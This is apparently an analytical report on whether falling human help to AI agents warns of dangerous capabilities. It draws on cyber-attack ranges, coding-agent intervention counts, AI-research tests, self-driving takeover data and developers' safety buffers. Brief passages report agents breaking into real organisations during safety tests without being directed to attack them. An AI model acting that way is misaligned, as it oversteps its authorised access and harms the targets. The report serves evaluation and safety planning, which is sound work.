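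Some benchmarks base their main score on agents that receive help. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent must reproduce a known flaw by making a program crash. The four levels of the test differ only in how much information the agent receives. At the lowest level, the agent has to look for a flaw without a description. The main score uses the next level, which adds a description that includes the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. The top two levels give away parts of the solution, as *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) points out.

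A rising CyberGym score at the main level therefore means that agents succeed more often with assistance, not that they can find such flaws alone, although they might be able to. A useful test of the early-warning claim would compare each new model's scores across levels on the same tasks. A shrinking gap between levels would suggest that agents were learning to supply the missing information themselves.

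CyberGym gives credit when an input crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) shows that an agent can pass this check by triggering a different defect from the one in the description. Such a pass is misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether the description helped, but it might reasonably count if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can find a real flaw.

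Help still matters on harder targets. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tests attacks on the kernel, the core of an operating system. Agents succeeded in 37 of 495 runs (7.5%) when they started without a working demonstration of the flaw, and in 113 of 495 (22.8%) when they started with one. When the researchers gave more time to five failed runs that had included the demonstration, one succeeded.

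These results date from September 2026, after agents had completed nearly all of Cybench without help. The gap between assisted and unaided runs had closed on easier tasks but remained wide on harder ones. A developer who looked only at the older tests could miss the remaining gap, so evaluators have to keep moving to harder tasks for assisted runs to remain useful.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

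The UK AI Security Institute runs a longer test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent works alone, and the evaluator measures partial progress by counting the steps it completes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range.

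In May 2026, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it.

The number of steps an agent completes measures its partial progress, but not how much help it would need to finish. Suppose two agents both stop after step 16 of a 32-step range, so they get the same score. The first needs an expert's help with step 17 and then completes the other 15 steps alone. The second needs help with all 16 remaining steps.

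The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack such equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the range that involved ordinary office systems. An expert could have helped the model past that obstacle so that AISI could test it on the rest of the range. About a month later, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

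A human-assisted run in April might have shown that the first version could already do most of the industrial part. Or it might have shown that the model failed there too, in which case the newer version must have improved on both. Either result would have been useful, and the unaided test couldn't provide it. Even so, a warning would have come only a month before the first unaided success.

A simple calculation suggests that the average step count on "The Last Ones" gives poor warning if a developer reads 16 out of 32 as halfway, with plenty of time left. If every step has the same chance of success and a run ends at the first failure, an agent that averages 16 steps passes each one about 95.3% of the time and has a 22% chance of completing all 32. An agent that averages 22 steps passes each one about 97.6% of the time and has a 46% chance of finishing.

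By this estimate, Opus 4.6 should already have been finishing the range occasionally. It would still fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, so its record doesn't rule out the estimate. Mythos Preview's three completions in ten are also compatible with the estimated 46% chance. With only ten runs per model, the evaluator can't tell whether the steps are roughly equally hard or whether a few hard ones stop most runs. In either case, an average of 16 steps suggested that completion could be very close.

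Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, so a developer who learned the average of 16 when Opus 4.6 was released had about two months before the first completion. That may be enough time to restrict access to a new model, but it is much shorter than the lags of eight or nine months for assisted scores. The comparison is loose because those lags end when a later model matches an average score, while the two-month gap ends when a model first completes a whole task.

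Counting steps equally also obscures which ones are difficult. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from the security company Irregular, describes a way to score each step of an attack by how hard it would be for a person. In its worked example, based on a ten-step operation, the hardest step scores 3.4 and one of the easier ones 0.8, with difficulty rising roughly exponentially as the score increases. An evaluator could use such scores to check whether a model gained six easy steps or six hard ones. The scores describe difficulty for people, though, and a step that is easy for a person may still stop an agent.

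### How the budget changes the trend

The number of steps an agent completes also depends on how long it is allowed to work. Evaluators usually set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model can read and write during a run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the range, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in seven tests, including the range. Larger budgets substantially improved hacking results, and newer models usually reached higher scores when they had a large budget. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the difference between an old model and a new one. A developer might see slow progress at that budget while the newest model is already close to finishing the attack at a larger one.

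They advise comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. AISI's own record only partly allows this, because AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 10 million tokens on "The Last Ones" and later models up to 100 million. A trend in each model's best result would therefore reflect both better models and a tenfold larger budget.

The same problem would affect measurements over time of how much help agents need, because a newer agent with a larger budget may get unstuck on its own before the expert steps in. The evaluator would have to rerun the older models with the new budget, as with a change of agent program.

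McFadyen and colleagues also note that agents in the hacking tests received feedback on whether they had completed the task, but not on partial progress. This is a small form of help, because it helps an agent decide whether to stop or keep trying. The result of a network attack may be obvious anyway, but on other tasks an agent might stop too early without this feedback. An evaluator should therefore record it and keep it the same for every model.

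OpenAI's published results on simulated networks don't show how many steps a failing model was from succeeding, because they include no measure of partial progress. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave each model a pass or a fail on each scenario after 16 trials. GPT-5, from August 2025, failed all four scenarios on which OpenAI reported results for both models. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four.

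The models in between didn't improve steadily either. GPT-5-Codex passed two of the four scenarios, but GPT-5.1 passed only one. Runs with hints, like those OpenAI had done for o3 and o4-mini, might have shown how close GPT-5 was.

OpenAI did issue a warning at the time without such a measure. It expected models to reach its "High" threshold for hacking soon because capability was already rising rapidly. Unaided scores alone can therefore give a developer some warning, at least once they start rising.

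Such warnings can still be too slow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. A developer that had extended the trend would have expected this ability around November 2026, but it arrived in April. Nobody can tell from these records whether measuring how much human help earlier models needed would have revealed the jump sooner. It might have if Opus 4.6 had needed only one or two interventions to finish long attacks, but probably not if Mythos Preview gained an ability that Opus 4.6 almost entirely lacked.

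### The missing series

The early-warning claim requires evidence that agents need less help from one model to the next until one completes a dangerous task alone. The evidence so far doesn't show this. Cybench and CVE-Bench vary the help agents get, but report results only for models from one period. The 32-step range tests several generations of models on the same task, but without help.

Irregular comes close to proposing such a record in *CyScenarioBench*, which describes private tests of long attacks that adapt to what the agent does. The company says its measures can track how autonomously a model works and any drop in the knowledge its operator needs, but it doesn't publish a series of those measures. The tests are private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but outsiders therefore can't check whether a trend existed.

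Irregular is also mainly interested in uplift. Evidence that a person needs less knowledge than before would support the early-warning claim only if the evaluator separately recorded what the person contributed and checked whether a later model could supply it.

The 32-step range would be a good place to collect the missing data. AISI already has unaided results for models released over many months, some of which stopped partway and some of which finished. An expert could rerun the older models, let each one work until it got stuck, and then give it the least help it needed to continue. If Opus 4.5 needed many interventions, Opus 4.6 a few, and Mythos Preview none or one, that would be the clearest evidence yet for the claim. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 needed about the same number and Mythos Preview then finished alone, assisted performance would clearly have failed to give warning.

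Such a study would look backwards, so the expert would know which models later succeeded and might help them less. Evaluators could reduce this bias by hiding the model's name and fixing the rules for help in advance. They would also have to keep the agents away from any published account of the range.

### From the range to real attacks

AISI's simulated ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network, because they have no active defenders and agents aren't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it couldn't tell from these tests whether the model would succeed against good defences. If the capability threshold concerns defended networks, the first completion of the range may be an early warning.

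A developer would then want to know how much help the agent needs once defenders are present. An expert might have to tell it which actions would attract attention or when to wait. These interventions would measure an ability that the original range doesn't test. The same model could therefore need no help on the original range and a great deal on one with defenders.

A leading model also succeeds before most attackers can use a model that capable. In a later comparison, AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, got as far on the 32-step range as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another downloadable model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. So defenders may have some extra months after the first leading model succeeds, as long as its developer restricts access and nobody steals it.

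People have already carried out something like a human-assisted run outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which AI did most of the work and people made only a few of the decisions. If the AI needed people to make those decisions, the fact that it needed so few would suggest that unaided attacks were close.

The count alone doesn't establish this, because people may make decisions that the agent doesn't need them to make. The campaign had no unaided run for comparison, and no earlier campaign had the same targets and methods, so a decline couldn't be calculated. The campaign was strong evidence for a separate claim, that people and AI together were already dangerous.

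Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into a real organisation's systems during a safety test in July 2026, one of several such incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. The order of events fits the early-warning claim, since a campaign in which humans made a few decisions came about eight months before agents broke into a target that nobody had told them to attack. But the two cases involved different models, targets and goals. Without a count of how much human help the agents needed on a common task, the eight-month gap can't serve as an estimate of lead time.

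## The record in software work, AI research and driving

Other fields have longer or larger records of human help than hacking, where no public test tracks how much help successive models need with the same attack. Programmers step in while coding agents work, and safety drivers take over from self-driving cars. In AI research, a recent test measured whether models can replace experts in choosing experiments. Nobody collected these figures to forecast danger, and the work in each field only partly resembles a dangerous task.

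### Interventions in software work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Interventions fell as the success rate rose, as the early-warning claim predicts, and Anthropic released two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in the same period. But the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the intervention count is an average over all sessions. If staff had brought more easy tasks to the agent, the count would have fallen even if they helped as much as before with the hard ones. Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded, which makes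 the doubling somewhat less certain.

Growing trust could also explain part of the fall. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off, which gives them fewer occasions to correct the agent, whatever its ability. Among all users, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, users did so over 40% of the time.

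Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. So the staff's interventions probably didn't fall just because people stopped paying attention. Trust could still have lowered the count if it led staff to give the agent larger pieces of work at a time, because each session would then have fewer, longer turns. If staff interrupted 9% of turns throughout, going from 60 turns per session to 37 would lower the count from 5.4 interruptions to 3.3.

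The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each model release, so Anthropic concluded that better models weren't the only cause. Trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed. These figures cover all users, so they don't establish why interventions fell among Anthropic's staff. That fall probably reflects both ability and trust, in unknown proportions, since trust alone is unlikely to have doubled the success rate on hard tasks.

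Many interruptions don't help the agent. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If the first share also held among Anthropic's staff, about 1.7 of the original 5.4 interventions per session would have been context or corrections.

A count of interruptions also misses help that the agent requests. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. When it stopped by itself, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for missing credentials or access 12% of the time. A user who picks the better of two approaches does much the same job as the expert in expert best-of-N.

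Programming is close to hacking in its tools and in how easily a program can check the result. The main difference is that a programmer wants the work finished and has no reason to wait to see whether the agent would recover alone. Anthropic concluded that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Counts of human interventions in ordinary use therefore probably overstate how much help agents need, and users might still be stepping in three times per session after the agent could do the work alone.

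### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose which experiments to run, a job experts used to do. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

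Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, at least two on each task. The best attempt at each task became the standard. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so its score comes from the other seven. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

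TasteVal removes the expert from a human-assisted run and measures how much worse the work gets. The measure was informative long before models matched the experts, rising from 0.03 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5.

But the pace changed abruptly in December 2025, when the doubling time for scores fell from about 14 months to about 3. Suppose models were a quarter as efficient as the experts at that point. They would need two doublings to match the experts, which would take 28 months at the old rate and 6 at the new one. A developer relying on the old trend would have lost 22 months of expected lead time, even though scores never jumped.

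The same runs show a much milder trend when scored only on the quality of the final result, not on how quickly the model reached it. The quality score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. The speed and quality scores can differ because progress often slows late in a run, so a model that ends only slightly ahead of the expert may have matched the expert's final result many hours earlier. A developer worried about faster AI research would care more about the speed score, while one worried about discoveries that experts can't make would care more about the quality score.

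Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best experts were still better than the models at judging whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of 540 final submissions from models contained a major component that was absent from the published literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

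The models also had less obvious help from a fast, reliable score on every task, which meant someone had already decided what counted as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, but the size of both suggests that the score helped the models considerably.

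The separate coding agent also helped, at least with the older models. GPT-4 could not have written code as well as Opus 4.8, so its score of 0.03 overstates what it could have done alone. The agent made little difference for a recent model like Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 with the agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth studying, and TasteVal does not test this. Anthropic's test of this skill, TASTE, uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who saw only the TasteVal result could wrongly conclude that models no longer need experts for research judgement in general.

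AI research is the closest of the three fields to a dangerous capability, because developers' safety frameworks already track its automation. But the tasks in TasteVal are much smaller and tidier than research at a leading laboratory, and they don't require coordinating with anyone else.

Inside a company, the human contribution is harder to isolate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that records how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing agents and checking their output would be strong evidence of automation. The record would need careful interpretation, because researchers also divide their time differently when a company changes its priorities, and an hour of reviewing can take more mental effort than an hour of coding.

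Researchers' total working time may not fall when agents need less help. If each experiment takes a tenth as much of a researcher's time but agents run ten times as many, the researchers work as much as before. Chan and colleagues expect a similar pattern in headcount, which may stay high or rise before full automation because people become more valuable while the remaining work depends on them. A developer should therefore track human time per experiment.

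Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing AI working alone with people and AI working together on the same research tasks. This would show whether agents still need a researcher's help, and the result would not depend on how busy the company's staff are.

### Takeovers in driving

Driving has the longest record. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. The state calls these events disengagements.

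The table compares miles driven per reported takeover with the dates of driverless service. Waymo (2019) published its own figure for 2018. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gave the figures for 2020 and, in *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), those for 2023. Inside Autonomous Vehicles covered 2021, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, covered 2025. In a letter to the state, Cruise (2022) gave the date of its permission to charge for rides.

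| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,017 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | – | Waymo opens its Phoenix service to the public (October) |
| 2021 | Lower than in 2020 | About 41,700 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – | California lets Cruise charge for driverless rides (June) |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No takeovers reported | 177,602 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco (August) and suspends Cruise's permits (October) |
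| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | Zoox opens its Las Vegas service to the public (September) |

The measure did identify the early leaders, as Waymo and Cruise had the best figures in 2020 and both went on to sell driverless rides. It was much worse for ranking companies. Cruise overtook Waymo in 2021 and reported no takeovers in 2023, but that October one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company halted operations nationwide (Claims Journal, 2024). Zoox's 2023 figure was ten times Waymo's, but Zoox opened its service to the public almost five years after Waymo did.

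Waymo's figure also got worse as its business grew. In 2021 the company did much more of its testing in San Francisco, where the cars met dense traffic and many cyclists and pedestrians. An analyst quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles blamed the decline on these conditions. A forecaster could have mistaken the decline for a loss of ability when Waymo had only moved to a harder test.

Companies could also choose easier driving to get a better number. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, said in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* that companies picked demonstration routes and limited what their cars attempted in order to avoid takeovers. Cruise was competing on this measure, but the objection doesn't depend on his motives. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about deployed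 AI in general. A failure rate reflects the conditions as well as the system, so comparing two systems requires similar conditions and the same rules for recording events.

Companies followed different rules for reporting takeovers by safety drivers. The Robot Report explains that when a simulation later showed the car would have driven safely without the takeover, some companies reported it and others left it out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that some manufacturers omitted takeovers they considered unnecessary. In principle, leaving these out brings the count closer to the number of times a car needed help, but it also lets a company decide afterwards which takeovers were necessary.

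Most takeovers depended on a person's judgement. Safety drivers started 191 of Waymo's 212 takeovers in 2023, and the car started the other 21. An earlier survey described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that takeovers started by the car fell as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers stayed frequent, which it attributed to a continued lack of trust. This lack of trust may have kept human help high after the cars' ability had risen, whereas in software, growing trust may have made help fall faster than ability rose.

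Small counts also make these rates imprecise. Zoox's figure of 177,602 miles per takeover came from only four takeovers, and one more would have lowered it to about 142,000. If takeovers occur independently, four events are compatible with a true rate between one per 69,000 miles and one per 650,000.

Takeovers began to fall years before driverless service started. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Cruise went from more than 500 takeovers per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to fewer than three in September 2016. At three per 1,000 miles, about 1.5% of five-mile trips would need a takeover. Cruise did not get permission to charge for driverless rides until almost six years later.

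That long delay greatly overstates the lead time a developer would have for dangerous agents. A taxi service needs extremely reliable cars because one failure can kill someone, but an attacker can keep trying after failures. An agent that completed 98.5% of attacks alone would already be far past any sensible warning point, which in the twelve-step example came while the agent still needed several interventions per run. Driving is still evidence that the need for help can decline long before unaided operation.

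### When nobody is in the car

A car without a safety driver can still get human help. A remote driver can operate it, or a remote assistant can advise it while it drives itself. By the standard used for agents, advice about a particular obstacle counts as help, but watching the car does not.

Cruise reported no takeovers in its first 6,400 miles without a safety driver. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* notes that in such a car, only a remote order to stop or a software failure notice would count as a takeover. The car would usually stop quickly, and remote staff might then advise it on what to do. Reporting zero takeovers therefore doesn't rule out human help.

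Suppose a safety driver has to take over a car once every 1,000 miles. The company then removes the driver, and remote staff advise the car once every 50 miles. Reported takeovers fall to zero, but people now help 20 times as often. The car may be safer than before, and one assistant may be able to serve many cars, but it still doesn't drive unaided.

Takeover records can also omit successful driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a release from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, explains that companies don't have to report takeovers when they operate under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Once a company moves its most reliable driving to that permit, its takeover reports cover only the driving it is still testing.

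California recorded about 3.27 million driverless test miles in 2023. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports only 552,895 for 2024, even though driverless travel was expanding. Cruise had driven 63% of the 2023 total before it stopped, but the other companies' test miles also fell by more than half, probably because Waymo had started carrying paying passengers under its deployment permit.

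California has now abandoned the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. In April 2026 the state adopted rules that require companies to report system failures, hard braking and driverless cars that become immobilised. The new definition of immobilisation takes account of cases where a person has to drive the car or a remote driver has to support it. The new reports should reveal some of the remote help that takeover reports missed, though remote advice that keeps a car moving may still go unrecorded.

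### Falling help without rising ability

In all three fields, recorded human help may fall because the system improved, because people chose to step in less, or because the help moved to a place where nobody counts it. In software, the help can move into fuller instructions at the start of a session. In AI research, it can move into a good scoring method or a second agent, and in driving, it can move to a remote office. The count alone doesn't show which of these causes applies.

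When reviewers correct fewer errors, a record of the errors they missed can distinguish improvement in the agent from less careful review. Suppose an agent makes 12 serious errors in 100 tasks and reviewers correct ten, so two get through. Some months later, reviewers correct only four in another 100 tasks. If the agent now makes five errors, one gets through and the agent has improved. If it still makes 12, eight get through and the reviewers have become less careful. Chan and colleagues propose keeping a very similar record in AI companies, by tracking defects in AI-generated work according to how much human review it received.

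In a test of a dangerous task, the evaluator should log every message the agent receives from a person or another model, including written instructions and answers to its questions. Otherwise some help will go uncounted, and an agent that gets advice through a chat tool will seem to need less help than one with an expert beside it.

Companies could also use ordinary sessions to estimate how much help the agent needs. When a programmer corrects the agent, the company could let it continue without the correction in a copy of the project, as an evaluator can do after an expert rejects an action. Doing this for a small random sample of sessions, with the users' consent, would show how much of a fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 came from changes in the agent and how much from changes in the people using it.

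## Setting safety buffers from needed help

A developer that trusts its measurements of how much help an agent needs must still decide how far that amount can fall before taking action. If it waits until the agent reaches the capability threshold, it will start building safeguards when it should already have them. It therefore sets an earlier trigger, and the gap between the trigger and the threshold is the safety buffer.

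### What the buffer has to cover

An agent can cross the trigger the day after a test, so the buffer has to cover the time until the next test plus the time the developer needs to put safeguards in place. It also has to allow for users and attackers who may find better prompts, tools or agent programs in that time, which would reduce the help the same model needs. The measurement may also be wrong, for instance because one expert helped more than another would have, and the buffer has to allow for that error too.

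OpenAI's experience with its model Astra gives some idea of how long safeguards take to put in place. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August, after a few days of internal tests, that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many of these workloads were still on hold on August 18. The company had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. It released Astra on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), about four weeks after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical.

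Four weeks is probably too short for planning. OpenAI had begun tightening its research systems earlier, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company had been planning since December 2025 as though its new models could pose a "High" risk, the lower threshold. A developer without that preparation would need longer.

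The buffer also depends on when the safeguards must be ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold needs them before release, but a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical. The August tests therefore gave some warning before release but none before development, because the model already existed.

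### From a numerical margin to judgement

In 2024 METR proposed a procedure for setting a safety margin. A developer runs a model on METR's tasks and converts the results into a single score in hours. It then raises the score to allow for gains from more training or several months of elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with the limit for its next step, such as storing the model's weights, releasing the model or training a larger one. If the developer needs to be 95% confident that the model is below a limit and the confidence interval includes that limit, it runs more tests or treats the model as over the limit.

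METR didn't know where most of the limits should be, but it offered one bound that it called very conservative. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that any of these actions would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The actions included training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods.

That bound no longer helps with leading models. METR later measured models by the length of task they complete half the time, and leading models reached about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026.

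METR also wanted evaluators to declare that their safety margin was sufficient, and wanted someone to check this later by comparing the model's projected abilities with its actual ones. A developer could do the same kind of check on a forecast of how much help a model will need.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models it tested and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It couldn't predict buffers with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The revised policy dropped the figure and, to avoid rushed elicitation, lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

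Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept two protections that don't require an exact buffer. Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The policy also set an earlier trigger for automated AI research, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold when a model reached that level, and it aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then.

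Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains no numerical buffer. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

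Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) comes closest to defining a buffer by time. It sets alert thresholds meant to show when a model may reach a capability threshold before Google's next full assessment. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have changed enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. If progress makes the buffer too small, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. The framework doesn't give a formula for the buffer's size.

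OpenAI's High threshold can serve as an early trigger for Critical. OpenAI used to have two lower levels too. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision that removed them, argues that the four levels were a useful scale for comparing models. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes a mix of low-effort tests and rarer, more rigorous ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues, which would tie some checks to training instead of fixed dates.

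Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider, at least every six months, whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. These reviews may not involve new tests, so six months isn't a reliable value for the test interval.

Anthropic's policy doesn't set a trigger based on how much expert help an agent needs. Google's description of its alert thresholds doesn't mention such a measure either, though it allows evaluation results, expert assessments and other information. OpenAI comes closer, because part of its definition of Critical is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". In September, OpenAI described Astra as able to do this under the looser condition of "without a person guiding each step". An agent that needs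 one correction per attack meets this looser condition but not the Critical one, and counting interventions would show the difference.

One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, and how much help agents need from researchers would be a candidate.

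### A rule based on needed help

Suppose needed help halves every d months, the developer tests every T months, and safeguards take M months to put in place. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger at one test, and the developer doesn't find out that models have passed it until the next test, T months later. The safeguards are ready M months after that. By then, needed help has fallen by a factor of 2^((T + M)/d), so the developer should set the trigger at 2^((T + M)/d) times the help needed at the capability threshold.

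With d = 4, T = 3 and M = 6, needed help halves 2.25 times in nine months, so the factor is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. In the twelve-step attack, a threshold of 50% unaided success corresponds to 0.67 interventions per run. The developer should therefore act when needed help falls to 3.2 interventions per run, when the agent succeeds alone only about 2% of the time.

Testing more often lets the developer set a later trigger. With monthly tests, it could wait until the agent needs only 2.3 interventions, when unaided success is about 8%. With tests every six months, it would have to act at 5.4 interventions, when unaided success is below 0.1%. Anthropic had a good reason to prefer thorough tests to hurried ones, but the longer interval requires a larger buffer.

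The formula doesn't yet allow for later elicitation or for measurement error. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a better program around one model reduced the help the model needed by about a quarter. If a similar improvement could happen after the test, the developer should raise the trigger from 3.2 to 4.2 interventions. Those experiments measured help in bits on research questions, so a developer would need its own estimate for hacking.

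The buffer must also allow for chance variation between runs. If an agent truly needs an average of 4.2 interventions, the measured average over ten assisted runs will be at least 0.9 too high about one time in twenty. To keep the risk of missing this level near 5%, the developer should act when the measured average falls below about 5.1, or about 5.8 with only three runs. These figures assume that failures are independent. METR found that results could vary greatly between runs even with identical agents and prompts, so a developer should measure the variation.

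Both allowances move the trigger to a point where the agent almost never succeeds alone. At 5.1 interventions, the agent would complete the twelve-step attack unaided about once in 700 attempts, and a developer has to be willing to spend money on safeguards against the attack at that point.

### When progress speeds up

No public record shows how fast needed help falls on a dangerous task, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a related trend. AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether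 they were exceptions or part of a faster trend.

Growth is similar in software. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview. METR's own figure in November 2026 was about 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software.

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, links these doubling times to needed help. An agent that fails r times per hour needs about r × L interventions on a task of L hours, and its time horizon at 50% success is ln(2)/r hours. Needed help is therefore about 0.69 × L divided by the time horizon, so it halves when the horizon doubles. On a 20-hour attack, an agent with a 5-hour horizon would need about 2.8 interventions and one with a 10-hour horizon about 1.4. Using the time horizon at 80% success changes the constant, but needed help still halves when the horizon doubles.

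The table applies this relationship to the twelve-step attack, with three months between tests and six months for safeguards. It leaves out the allowances for elicitation and measurement error.

| Months for help to halve | Multiple of help at the threshold | Interventions at the trigger | Unaided success at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2% |
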